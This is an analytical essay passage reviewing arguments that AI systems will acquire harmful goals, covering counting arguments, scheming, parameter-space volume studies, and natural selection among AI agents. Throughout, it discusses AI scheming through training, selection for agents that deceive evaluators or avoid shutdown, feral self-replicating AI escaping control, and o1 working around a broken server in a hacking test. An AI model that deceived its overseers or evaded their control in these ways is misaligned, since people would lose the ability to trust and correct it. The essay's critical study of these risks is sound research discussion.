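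Yudkowsky doesn't think people could buy their sunlight either. The law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but it doesn't show that trading with a neighbour is always more profitable than taking its land. It doesn't follow that taking is always more profitable, though, and commenters objected that his essay never shows it would be for an AI. That would depend on how well people could resist and what they had to offer.

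The essay also assumes that at least one AI would want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky's main reason is that companies will keep building more persistent AIs, because those solve harder problems and earn more money. His example is OpenAI's o1 model, which got around a broken server to complete a hacking test. o1 was persistent at a task people had set, but an AI could be very persistent and still have a goal that it can finish.

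### Are these drives the only real goals?

The philosopher Nick Land, an early accelerationist, rejects the distinction between instrumental and final goals that the argument relies on. In Land's view, Omohundro's drives are the only real final goals. He argues that nature has never produced a final goal except by exaggerating an instrumental one, and that an AI devoted to improving its own intelligence will outcompete any AI with another goal. Land therefore rejects the orthogonality thesis. He also welcomes the outcome he predicts, which requires a value premise in addition to his claims about what will happen.

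But two agents can behave alike when energy is scarce and still have different goals. Suppose two robots compete all night for a greenhouse's only charger, one so it can water the tomatoes and the other so it can sweep the floor. An observer couldn't tell which robot had which goal until both were charged and started work.

Land's claim about origins has a similar gap. People may enjoy sweet food because sugar helped their ancestors survive, but someone who orders a diet cola isn't looking for energy.

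Land could answer that the competition never ends, so any robot that interrupts its charging to water tomatoes will disappear. Whether selection among AI systems is that severe is an empirical question. Even if it is, a robot that plans to water the tomatoes after it has won can charge just as single-mindedly as one that values only charge. Selection would favour both equally for as long as the competition lasted.

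## Counting arguments about possible goals

Turner and colleagues count ways of assigning rewards and find that most of them favour keeping options open. Other writers count goals, and argue that the goal an AI ends up with will probably be bad for people because far more possible goals are bad for people than good. This is a counting argument, which treats an outcome as likely because it occurs in most of the possible cases.

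A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. In *The Second Law of Intelligence*, Fadli (2025) argues that settings of the weights that produce bad goals vastly outnumber those that produce the intended goal, so a network will drift towards bad goals much as a gas expands.

### Training compared with a gas

Counting arrangements predicts what a gas will do because physicists also know how to weight the arrangements and how the gas moves among them. They give equal weight to arrangements with the same energy. This choice fits Newton's laws, under which a set of arrangements keeps the same total volume as it evolves, and gives correct predictions for real gases. The molecules collide billions of times a second, so the gas soon passes through a fair sample of its arrangements. If the gas is in a canister in a greenhouse and the valve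 stays shut, the arrangements that fill the greenhouse are still more numerous, but the gas can't reach them.

Engineers train most neural networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They start with random weights, usually drawn from a bell curve. A program measures the network's errors on a small batch of examples, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce them, and repeats this with new batches. The random start gives a probability distribution over settings of the weights. To turn it into probabilities for goals, we would need to know which settings produce which goals.

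SGD also moves differently from a gas. With a constant step size, it heads towards a setting with low error and then bounces around nearby because the examples are chosen at random (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, 2017). According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would behave like a physical system at a fixed temperature if this noise were the same everywhere and equally strong in all directions. Scherlis and Belrose note in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) that in practice the noise is stronger in directions where errors rise steeply. They add that even an algorithm with the right kind of noise would take unrealistically long to explore the possibilities.

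Training could still produce each kind of network about as often as random sampling would, even though it finds them differently. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### Carlsmith on scheming

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) applies a counting argument to scheming, in which a model behaves well during training because it expects this to bring it power later. Suppose a company trains a greenhouse robot and rewards it for ripe tomatoes. A robot that wants ripe tomatoes will score well. So will a robot that wants as many paperclips or staples as possible over all time, provided it realises that growing tomatoes will get it through training with its goal intact. More goals therefore lead to high scores through scheming than through honest work, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

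Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument. He is wary of it because training might favour one class of models even if that class has few members, just as someone who prefers Mexican food may choose a Mexican restaurant in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. He gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we know of some reason why training would avoid them.

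Both versions also assume that scheming works. Carlsmith doubts this, because training keeps changing a model while it schemes. If you stacked bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine continually rewired your brain to make you stack them better, you might end up caring about bricks instead of the charity.

### Belrose and Pope's parody

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning wrongly predicts overfitting, in which a network gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. In one experiment, a network trained on 992 addition problems, with numbers of up to four digits, learned to solve problems it had not seen. There are 100 million possible pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair is about 430 million digits long.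 Requiring correct answers to the 992 training problems shortens that number by only 4,267 digits, and nearly all the remaining assignments are wrong on almost every other problem.

Networks can represent the bad assignments too. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on a separate set of examples. The resulting "poisoned" networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. In one case, ordinary training passed close to many such networks but ended at a network that got 98.5% of new examples right.

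Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give possibilities equal probability when we know of no reason to favour any of them. The resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities, as they did with Thorstad's harmless states. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose a gardener stretches a string at random across a round flower bed. How likely is the string to be longer than one side of the largest equilateral triangle that fits in the bed?

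- If we choose the string's two ends at random on the edge, the probability is 1/3.
- If we choose a random point on a random radius and lay the string across it at right angles, the probability is 1/2.
- If we choose the string's midpoint at random from the area of the bed, the probability is 1/4.

All three calculations are correct. To choose between them, we would have to know how the gardener places the string.

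A commenter on the essay replied that friendly goals will take up a tiny share of the possibilities however we divide them, unless we build in very specific information. The essay's author answered that the vast majority of DNA sequences that could produce something as intelligent as a mouse might produce creatures without legs, but it isn't hard for selection to produce legs. The commenter also suggested, using invented numbers, that a superintelligent network with random weights might have a 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ chance of being friendly, but that training could raise this to perhaps 50%. On those numbers, the final estimate depends almost entirely on beliefs about training.

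### Counting weights instead of functions

Critics of Belrose and Pope's essay answered that the parody is wrong to count functions, meaning complete sets of answers. Many settings of the weights can produce the same function, and simple functions have more such settings than complicated ones.

Suppose a tiny network has 20 on/off switches instead of weights. The correct rule fixes 5 switches and the other 15 make no difference, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 settings produce it. There are also 1,000 functions that overfit by memorising the examples, and each fixes all 20 switches, so only one setting produces it. The overfitting functions outnumber the correct rule by 1,000 to 1, but the settings that produce the correct rule outnumber those that overfit by about 33 to 1.

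This defends counting arguments against the parody, but it doesn't settle whether schemers are common. In the comments, Steven Byrnes argues that they could be, because a short program can read its goal from random bits in memory and then pursue it. If a schemer gives the right answers during training whatever its goal is, those bits can take any value.

In the switch network, whether schemers outnumber honest models depends on how many switches scheming needs. Suppose an honest model fixes 12 switches, which leaves 2⁸ = 256 settings. If a schemer needs 10 switches for planning and deception, the other 10 can encode any goal, which gives 1,024 settings. If it needs 14, only 64 settings are left. Byrnes accepts that deception takes more computation, because the model has to keep track of both the truth and the false story it tells. But he argues that anyone who asks about a powerful AI has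 already assumed that it can plan and deceive.

Carlsmith thinks that schemers gain only a little from having simpler goals. In a rough calculation, a model with a trillion weights needs at most a millionth of its capacity to represent a concept such as honesty, and even less extra capacity if it has already learned the concept. But a millionth of its capacity is still a million weights. If the chance of training producing a network really depended on how many weight settings implement it, and each freed weight only doubled that number, freeing a million weights would multiply it by 2^1,000,000. Small differences in complexity could therefore decide the outcome in either direction.

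Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their objection to counting arguments can't support so low a figure, because refuting an argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. They would need evidence about what training favours. They point out that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it sees a chance to escape. This is reasonable, but they discuss it only briefly and don't show how to get from it to 0.1%.

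### Measuring shares of parameter space

Researchers have tried to measure the weighting directly. Parameter space is the space of all possible settings of a network's weights. According to the volume hypothesis, networks generalise well mainly because the settings that generalise take up much more of this space than the other settings that fit the training data.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues (2020) repeatedly trained networks with SGD until the networks made no errors on the training data, and estimated how often this produced each function. They then estimated how often randomly drawn weights would produce the same function, counting only networks with no training errors. The two probabilities were closely correlated, and a tiny fraction of the functions accounted for most of the results in both cases. They conclude that SGD is not the main reason networks favour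 simple functions, although it has smaller effects of its own.

Random drawing won't work for a language model, so Scherlis and Belrose start from a trained network and measure the volume of the region around it. They pick a random direction in parameter space, find how far they can move before the network's predictions change by more than 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits of information), and repeat this for many directions. If the network has n weights and the distance in a given direction is r, the region's volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ.

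That exponent makes the measurement difficult. With 31 million weights, a direction that extends 1% further than another adds over 10^130,000 times as much to the average, so a few rare directions can account for almost all the volume, and a simple random sample usually misses them. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by using records from training to sample more often in directions where the network's behaviour changes slowly.

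For Pythia 31M, a small language model, random weights have an estimated 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million chance of landing in the region around the trained network. That is about as likely as correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. The region shrank as the model learned more during training.

Scherlis and Belrose also compared ordinary and poisoned versions of an image classifier with 3.4 million weights. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, but after about 30,000 steps it began to overfit and its volume fell below the ordinary network's. This fits the volume hypothesis, although they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. They also measured only a single region around each network. As *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out, a kind of network can be common even if each of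 its regions is small, as long as there are enough of them.

Other tests of the hypothesis give mixed results. In some experiments, networks found by random sampling generalised poorly. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that these experiments used different amounts of training data from the more favourable ones. They used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many settings give each combination of training and test accuracy, and found that SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training data grew. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorisation, a simple model of neural networks, the hypothesis fails when the network is wide relative to its depth and holds when it is deep relative to its width.

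None of this work measures how much of parameter space belongs to each goal. The researchers group networks by their answers to a set of inputs, and an honest network and a scheming one could give identical answers throughout training. To separate them, we would need inputs on which they behave differently or a way to read goals from the weights. With either, we could check the trained model directly. Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates will eventually help detect scheming, but they haven't tested this.

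Random starting weights are also a poor guide to later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, because those stages start from a model that has already learned from a large amount of text.

### The "Second Law of Intelligence"

Fadli turns the gas analogy into an equation. Suppose an AI might pursue any of n goals, and let pᵢ be the probability that it pursues goal i, as inferred from its behaviour. Its "ethical entropy" is

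S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

which is zero if the AI always pursues the same goal and reaches its maximum, ln n, if all the goals are equally likely. The proposed law is

dS/dt = σ − γ.

Here σ is the rate at which random noise and loopholes in the training reward raise the entropy, and γ is the rate at which "alignment work", such as training on human feedback, lowers it. Fadli holds that σ is never negative, so entropy can't fall without alignment work.

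Ethical entropy measures how varied an AI's goals are, not how bad they are. An AI that always tries to poison the tomatoes has an entropy of zero, while one that grows them properly 90% of the time and does one other thing the rest of the time has an entropy of 0.33 nats. Fadli acknowledges that zero entropy means perfect alignment only if the single goal is the intended one, but the law has no term that specifies the goal.

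The law also can't hold in general, because entropy is at its maximum when all n goals are equally likely, and any noise that changes those probabilities must lower it.

Fadli calculates the least alignment work that keeps a model stable as

γ_crit = (λ_max/2) ln N,

where N is the number of weights and λ_max measures how strongly the model responds to changes in its most sensitive direction. For a model with 7 billion weights and λ_max = 1.2, this gives 13.6. The formula assumes that the effective number of dimensions grows with ln N, which Fadli says needs a more rigorous justification.

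Fadli checked the theory by simulating 20 runs without alignment work and 20 with γ = 20.4. Average entropy rose from 0.32 to 1.69 nats in the first group and fell to zero in the second. But the simulation only solved the law's own equation numerically and contained no language model, so it could only show that subtracting a large enough γ makes entropy fall.

### Testing the law on language models

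Fadli (2025), in *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models*, used real models from the Llama 3, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 families. In each family, Fadli compared a "base" model with one that had received more safety training. Base versions of Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 were not publicly available, so Fadli used earlier or less safety-trained models instead.

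Each model answered each of 100 test prompts 100 times. Fadli trained a small language model, T5-base, on 1,500 hand-labelled answers to sort responses into five categories: helpful and aligned, helpful but misaligned, rightly refusing, wrongly refusing, and off-topic. It matched the human labels 94.2% of the time. The entropy of the categories averaged 0.70 nats for the base models and 0.12 for the tuned ones.

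These scores show that the tuned models behaved more consistently, which alone doesn't mean that the base models behaved worse. A model that answers a borderline question helpfully half the time and properly refuses the other half scores ln 2, or 0.69 nats, without ever misbehaving.

Fadli also simulated 1,000 steps of interaction and reports that entropy rose by about 0.013 nats per step in the base models and hardly at all in the tuned ones. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives the "effective alignment work", about 0.012 nats per step. Three simulated scenarios also compared a less aligned system with a more aligned one:

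| Scenario | Final entropy, less aligned (nats) | Final entropy, more aligned (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Self-driving car at junctions | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| Film recommendations | 0.74 | 0.18 |

The figure of 0.012 is a fitted parameter. Fadli assumed that the base models produced entropy at a constant rate with almost no alignment work, and defined alignment work as the difference between that rate and the tuned models' rate. If the tuned models had drifted half as fast as the base models, the same subtraction would have given about 0.006, and the law would have looked equally successful.

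The numbers also conflict. A rise of 0.013 nats per step would add 13 nats in 1,000 steps, but the entropy of five categories can't exceed ln 5, or 1.61 nats. Even a model starting at zero entropy would reach that limit in about 124 steps. In the chatbot scenario, entropy rose by 0.36 nats over 500 interactions, or 0.0007 per interaction, about one-eighteenth of the reported rate. That is below Fadli's proposed stability threshold of 0.001, so the drifting chatbot would count as stable.

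A deeper mismatch is that the law describes how a model's goals change as training alters its weights, while the experiment prompted finished models, whose weights stay fixed. The tuned models had already received their safety training, and their entropy stayed low without further alignment work. If anything, this counts against the claim that alignment needs continuous effort.

To test the law properly, researchers would take a model with public weights, use the law to predict how fast its ethical entropy should rise, and then continue training it on a harmless task without safety feedback. If the entropy stayed level or fell, the law would have failed.

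## Models and simulations of natural selection among AI systems

Natural selection might explain how an AI comes to have a particular goal, which counting possible goals doesn't do. Selection makes some traits more common than others, whether or not anyone wants them. It has produced many selfish and aggressive animals, and the theory doesn't require flesh or DNA, so some writers expect it to produce selfish AI.

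### The conditions for selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. Individuals must differ, they must pass their differences on to their offspring, and some variants must leave more offspring than others.

Suppose tomato growers use software agents to run their greenhouses. Every month they replace all the agents with copies of the ones that report the best harvests. At first, one agent in ten exaggerates its harvests, so growers copy it 1.1 times as often as an honest agent, and the copies exaggerate too. The ratio of exaggerators to honest agents starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each month. After ten months it is 2.59 to 9, so about 22% of the agents exaggerate. After 50 months, about 93% do.

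Suppose the growers also audit the new copies and delete a fraction c of the exaggerators. The odds then change by a factor of 1.1 × (1 − c) each month, so exaggerators become rarer if c is more than 1/11, about 9%. If the growers delete 15% of them, exaggerators fall from 10% of the agents to about 5% in ten months.

The Price equation covers every case of this kind. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in this form:

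change in the average of z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average of (z′ − z).

Here z is any trait, f is an individual's fitness (the number of copies it leaves), and f̄ is the average fitness. The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. The second term is the average difference in the trait between parents (z) and their offspring (z′), weighted by each parent's number of offspring.

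For the greenhouse agents, let z be 1 for an exaggerator and 0 for an honest agent. The covariance in the first month is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1/1.01, or 0.0089, so the exaggerators' share rises from 10% to 10.9%. If the growers retrained agents instead of deleting them, and retraining made 5% of the exaggerators' copies honest, the second term would be −0.0054 and the share would reach only 10.3%.

The Price equation is true of any population because it is only a way of calculating how average traits change, given how many copies each variant leaves and how faithfully it passes on its traits. But the figure of 1.1 in the example is invented. If growers weighed the tomatoes before copying an agent, an agent that exaggerated might leave only 0.9 times the usual number of copies, and the same arithmetic would eliminate exaggerators. Finding out whether selection favours deceptive AI therefore requires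 measuring fitness, which can't be derived from the theory.

### Hendrycks on competition

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI development will meet all three conditions for natural selection and that the most successful agents will be selfish. He expects companies to create variation by adapting agents to different tasks and constraints, then to copy the designs that do well and drop the others. He also argues that competition will push companies and armies to hand more decisions to AI and check fewer of them, because those that hold back will lose to their rivals.

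In Hendrycks's example, one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so it should generally do better. By the same reasoning, competition favours agents that deceive people, gather power and avoid being switched off. Hendrycks adds that a few careful developers can't prevent this, because less altruistic agents will outcompete theirs.

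But extra options help only an agent that uses them well. A company whose agent breaks the law may face fines and lose customers, and other companies may then choose not to copy the agent. Hendrycks partly allows for this by imagining an agent that breaks the law only when the profits exceed the fines. Whether such agents would leave more copies depends on how often people catch them and on the consequences, which vary between industries and countries.

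Hendrycks also points out that AI generations could be very short. Biological evolution often needs hundreds or thousands of years to change a population noticeably, while millions of generations of AI might pass within a human lifetime. That speed could leave people less time to respond, but we can't infer from it which traits will spread, because more generations magnify a disadvantage as much as an advantage.

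Hendrycks answers the objection that nobody knows how future AI will work by pointing out that people predicted eclipses long before they understood gravity. They could because they had long records of earlier eclipses. The nearest equivalent for natural selection is the record of plants and animals, so his argument depends on how closely AI development resembles their evolution.

### Domestication

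Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that AI development looks more like dog breeding than like evolution in the wild. AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but people with foresight decide which systems to copy. Companies, regulators and customers want obedient and helpful products. Even intense market competition might therefore favour docile AI, just as breeders have favoured docile dogs.

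In Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry's test for domestication is whether people control an animal's reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since many roam and choose their own mates. People have bred some dogs, such as pit bulls, to be aggressive towards other animals but not towards their owners.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could make AI systems selfish if they "go feral", reproducing and competing without human control. They disagree with him about whether market competition already counts as selection of this kind.

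Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, explains why independent reproduction might matter so much. An animal that tastes a bitter berry can spit it out without having to be poisoned first. Its sense of taste substitutes for natural selection, which long ago killed off many animals that ate such berries. Hunger, fear and the urge to dominate rivals have similar origins. AI systems have not had to find their own electricity or make their own copies, so evolution has not given them these drives. People select them for usefulness, which Heylighen expects to make them submissive. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* likewise holds that computers can't evolve into humanity's successors unless they learn to replicate without human help.

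Lewontin's conditions don't require independence, though. The exaggerating greenhouse agents never copy themselves, yet their share of the population more than doubles in ten months. People who control the copying can change the criteria or stop, but they may not notice what they are selecting for. Heylighen's own discussion provides an example, because the same pressure to please users can produce chatbots that encourage people's delusions, which few people would choose deliberately.

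### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the journal *PNAS*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens. This is close to Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domesticated and feral AI. But Müller and his colleagues think that breeding offers much less protection than Boudry and Friederich believe, and that AI development is moving towards an ecosystem scenario.

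*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, objects to comparing AI with farm animals mainly because the two are selected for different traits. Breeders have mostly selected animals for traits that don't affect human control, such as milk yield in cows, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may help it escape control.

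Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that people have been making chess programs stronger for decades without making them harder to control. This example offers only limited support, because a chess program's skill is confined to the board, while an agent that writes software and sends emails is practising skills that would also help it evade its operators. Still, Müller and colleagues' objection establishes only that systems become better able to escape, not that they become more inclined to.

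They also object that nobody solely controls the breeding. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. A company may select for docility, but social media platforms may then select for engagement and criminals for skill at attacking computers. Boudry replies that crops and dogs also had thousands of breeders, who selected for many different traits. If people want different things from AI, all AI is less likely to converge on one selfish type. An AI bred by criminals is dangerous because of what the criminals want, much as cigarettes are addictive because tobacco companies wanted sales.

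This is a good reason to doubt that every AI would become selfish. But the cigarette example also shows that buyers can keep choosing a product that harms them. Breeding serves whoever does the selecting, and only as far as they can judge what they are getting.

Both sides are more worried about AI that has escaped control altogether. Müller and colleagues warn that any imperfect attempt to remove it will select for resistance, as antibiotics do in bacteria. Suppose each clean-up of the internet deletes 99% of ordinary feral copies but only half of the resistant ones, which start as one copy in 10,000. Each clean-up multiplies the ratio of resistant to ordinary copies by 50. After three, about 93% of the surviving copies are resistant, although far fewer copies remain in total unless they have had time to multiply.

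Boudry accepts that feral AI would be hard to eradicate but expects an arms race that neither side wins, in which docile AI could help to hunt the feral systems. He points out that computer viruses have not destroyed the internet and that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The comparison with computer viruses is only partly reassuring, because people write them. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* notes that the viruses of the 1980s copied themselves but did not evolve. Boudry also acknowledges that our ancestors exterminated several large animal species, but thinks this precedent doesn't apply because feral AI would face competition from docile AI.

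A commenter on Boudry's essay further supported the domestication view by comparing feral dogs with wolves. Unlike wolves, feral dogs descend from animals that people bred, and they still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. An escaped AI would similarly start with the traits its developers had selected. How long it kept them would depend on whether they helped or hindered its copying.

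### The letters in *PNAS*

In July 2026, *PNAS* published a letter from Boudry, who argued that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close AI is to dangerous Darwinian evolution. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) gave three main reasons for concern.

People will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare, catastrophic failures hard to find. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that there is some risk, but says that breeders managed for millennia without understanding genetics. The difference in scale weakens this answer, because breeders never made millions of copies of one animal. If an AI agent fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses, a test of 1,000 uses has a 99% chance of missing the problem. Ten million uses would then produce about 100 disasters.

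Müller and colleagues' second reason is that deception gives AI leverage over people, whether it comes from evolution or from training. Boudry distinguishes deception from its appearance. A moth with false eyes on its wings deceives birds in the biological sense, because the pattern spread by helping moths survive. A language model may write a deceptive message because its training text contains many deceptive people, but fooling someone doesn't cause the model to be copied more. This claim about fitness could hold for some systems but not others, and even where it holds, the message can still mislead the person who receives it.

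The third reason is that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests, some by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Müller and colleagues say this copying is not yet a result of evolution but could make an ecosystem possible. Boudry's main reply to their call for urgent regulation is that precaution also has drawbacks, such as losing the benefits of technologies that people delay or ban. Weighing those benefits against a small chance of catastrophe requires a value judgment that evolutionary theory doesn't provide.

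The two sides still agree on much, including a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) point out that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems won't help regulators much until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing both what a model can do and whether the whole system around it can replicate, vary and inherit changes.

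### Parasites in Tierra

For decades, researchers have watched programs evolve without people choosing which ones reproduce. The ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a virtual world in which small programs copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for memory and processing time. Ray set no task for them, so the only selection pressure was for fast replication.

Shorter programs took less time to copy, so programs became shorter. Some then began to run other programs' copying code instead of their own. According to *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, hyper-parasites that exploited these parasites appeared next, as did programs with a kind of immunity. Later still, some programs cooperated.

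Avida, a more recent system, works similarly. When one of its programs copies itself, an error may replace an instruction with a random one. *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* lists the conditions Avida meets, which are the same as Lewontin's. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* therefore describes research of this kind as experiments on real evolution, not simulations of it.

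Tierra is good evidence that if programs compete only to make copies, some will probably exploit others, even without intelligence or any intention to cheat. But Ray built a world in which every program could copy itself and only copying counted, so Tierra doesn't show whether AI companies or the internet will reward copying in the same way. Cooperation also appeared in Tierra, so selection for copying doesn't produce only exploitation.

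The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to current AI. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one and uses a language model to write a modified version. It tests the new agent on programming tasks and uses the results to choose which agents to modify next. Improving an agent means editing its code, so an agent that gets better at the tasks may also get better at improving agents.

Müller and colleagues cite this system as a sign that AI is gradually moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose both of its main tests, SWE-bench, a set of software bugs to fix, and Polyglot, a set of coding exercises. Boudry is right, because an agent that scores badly is unlikely to leave descendants even if it has a drive to reproduce. But controlling the tests protects people only if a high score means what they think it means.

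### When AI systems design their successors

Harris models what happens when people choose which AI systems to run, but the systems design their own successors. The possible programs form an infinite branching tree, and each program proposes successors with probabilities that people don't control. People do control fitness, which the model defines as the computing power they give to each program's descendants. A lineage never returns to an earlier design.

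Harris shows that fitness can fall even when people keep rewarding the programs they prefer. If each program proposes only one successor and every successor is worse than its parent, fitness falls at every step, because people can choose only among the available programs.

A program's long-term success depends on what Harris calls its lineage exponent, the factor by which its descendants multiply per generation in the long run. Suppose program A has a fitness of 2, but all its descendants have a fitness of 0.5. Program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 1. If we start with one unit of each, A's line grows to 2 units, then shrinks to 1 and then to 0.5, while B's stays at 1. A's line has an exponent of 0.5 and eventually disappears, although A itself was twice as fit as B.

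Fitness rises to the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every program has at least a fixed probability, η, of proposing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more copies like itself. Even if η is only 1%, the locked copies preserve every gain in fitness, and the fittest ones gradually take over. A weaker condition is that each program has a probability η of proposing a successor at least as fit as itself. Under that condition, with η at 1%, the long-run average fitness could be as low as 1% of the highest reachable level.

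If fitness has no upper limit, locking isn't enough either. An extremely fit new program can vastly outnumber all the old locked copies and then produce many useless successors, so poor programs can repeatedly make up a large share of the population. Even when fitness settles at its maximum, the outcome may be bad for people, because a tiny share of rogue programs may remain and a single one might be able to cause a catastrophe.

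Harris then asks when this process selects for deception. Suppose a program's fitness is the sum of a contribution from real ability and a contribution from fooling its evaluators, and any level of ability can occur with any level of deception. Under the two conditions for rising fitness, both contributions go to their maximum. If ability can contribute at most 10 units and deception at most 3, the population approaches programs with a fitness of 13.

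This result matters to the domestication debate because deception spreads in Harris's model even though people control all the copying. Boudry answers that AI companies retrain models they catch deceiving people. If that made deception reduce fitness overall, selection would favour honest programs, by the same theorem. The model therefore doesn't predict deceptive AI, because the outcome depends on whether fooling the evaluators increases fitness, as the greenhouse growers found.

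Harris suggests replacing human judgement with objective tests. The growers could weigh the tomatoes instead of reading the agents' reports. An agent might still find a way to make the scales read high, but selection would no longer favour lying to growers in particular. Harris is cautious about applying the results, since the programs in the model can't communicate, form alliances or adjust their designs in response to what people do.

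### Fisher's theorem and the case for variety

The founders of effective accelerationism appeal to Fisher's theorem when they argue for variety. The theorem is a special case of the Price equation. If the trait z is fitness itself and offspring are exactly like their parents, the second term vanishes, leaving

change in average fitness = Var(f)/f̄.

A variance is never negative, so average fitness can't fall, and it rises faster when individuals differ more in fitness.

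The requirement that offspring match their parents is a serious restriction. With enough mutation, the fittest type may lose, because most of its offspring are less fit. Harris gives a formula for the growth of a population around a fitness peak when its offspring mutate. Suppose two traits vary, and one peak is twice as high as another but only a tenth as wide. If mutations are about as large as the narrow peak is wide, the population on the high peak is multiplied by 0.76 each generation and the one on the low peak by 0.90. Harris cites experiments with viruses that confirmed this effect, which biologists call survival of the flattest.

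AI systems that redesign themselves fit the theorem's assumptions even less well, since a successor may have little in common with its parent. Average fitness in Harris's model can fall at every step, and variety alone doesn't prevent this.

Even where Fisher's theorem applies, it is an argument only for variety in fitness, which selection removes. Once every greenhouse agent exaggerates, they all have the same fitness and the variance is zero. By then average fitness has risen from 1.01 to 1.1, as the theorem requires, but the growers can no longer believe any of the agents' reports. Fitness measures how much an agent is copied, so a rise in fitness is progress only if people copy the right things. The theorem therefore doesn't show that variety will make civilisation better, though there may be good economic reasons to encourage it.

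### Selection, learning and search

Selection is also slow when the best variants are rare. A variant that leaves 1.1 times as many copies as its rivals needs about 145 generations to grow from one in a million to half the population. AI systems could improve much faster by other means, and Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare three of them in a mathematical model:

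- In Darwinian evolution, individuals inherit fixed behaviour, and those that behave well leave more offspring.
- In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn during their lives and pass on what they have learned.
- In agent-directed evolution, individuals also create several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. They decide how many variants to try.

In each generation of the model, conditions favour one of two actions, and only the individuals that chose it reproduce. If conditions favour the first action 80% of the time, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when 80% of its members choose that action. A lineage in which everyone chose it would die out the first time conditions favoured the other. Lo and Zhao measure how much growth a lineage loses by departing from the best split. If its members split evenly between the two actions, for example, it typically grows about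 18% less per generation than it could. The loss has the same mathematical form as the penalty for false beliefs in Qian's theory of value.

When learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution adapts fastest in the long run, followed by Lamarckian and then Darwinian evolution. Trying more variants always speeds up adaptation, but with diminishing returns. For the easiest problems, the gain grows with the logarithm of the number of variants, so going from 100 variants to 1,000 adds about as much as going from 10 to 100. For harder problems, the gain approaches a ceiling.

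These results assume that the agents test their variants against the right target. If the evaluator wrongly treats an even split as ideal, the agents' scores improve until they split evenly, and the lineage keeps losing 18% of its possible growth. Trying more variants only makes them reach the even split sooner.

Natural selection can eventually correct this error in Lo and Zhao's model, because it acts on real outcomes and not on the evaluator's scores, but it may take a long time. If a lineage with the right behaviour started as one in a million, it would typically need about 72 generations to become half the population, and the mistaken evaluator would give it worse scores throughout.

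## Arguments from the material AI is made of

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that machines will displace people no matter what goals the machines are given. Their argument, called substrate-needs convergence, applies selection to hardware as well as programs. Other writers start from the same contrast between silicon and living cells but reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that a machine that doesn't have to keep itself alive can't really want anything.

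### Substrate-needs convergence in six steps

*Substrate Needs Convergence*, a short summary of the theory, limits it to fully self-sufficient machine ecosystems, which would run their own mines, refineries and chip factories. The argument then goes:

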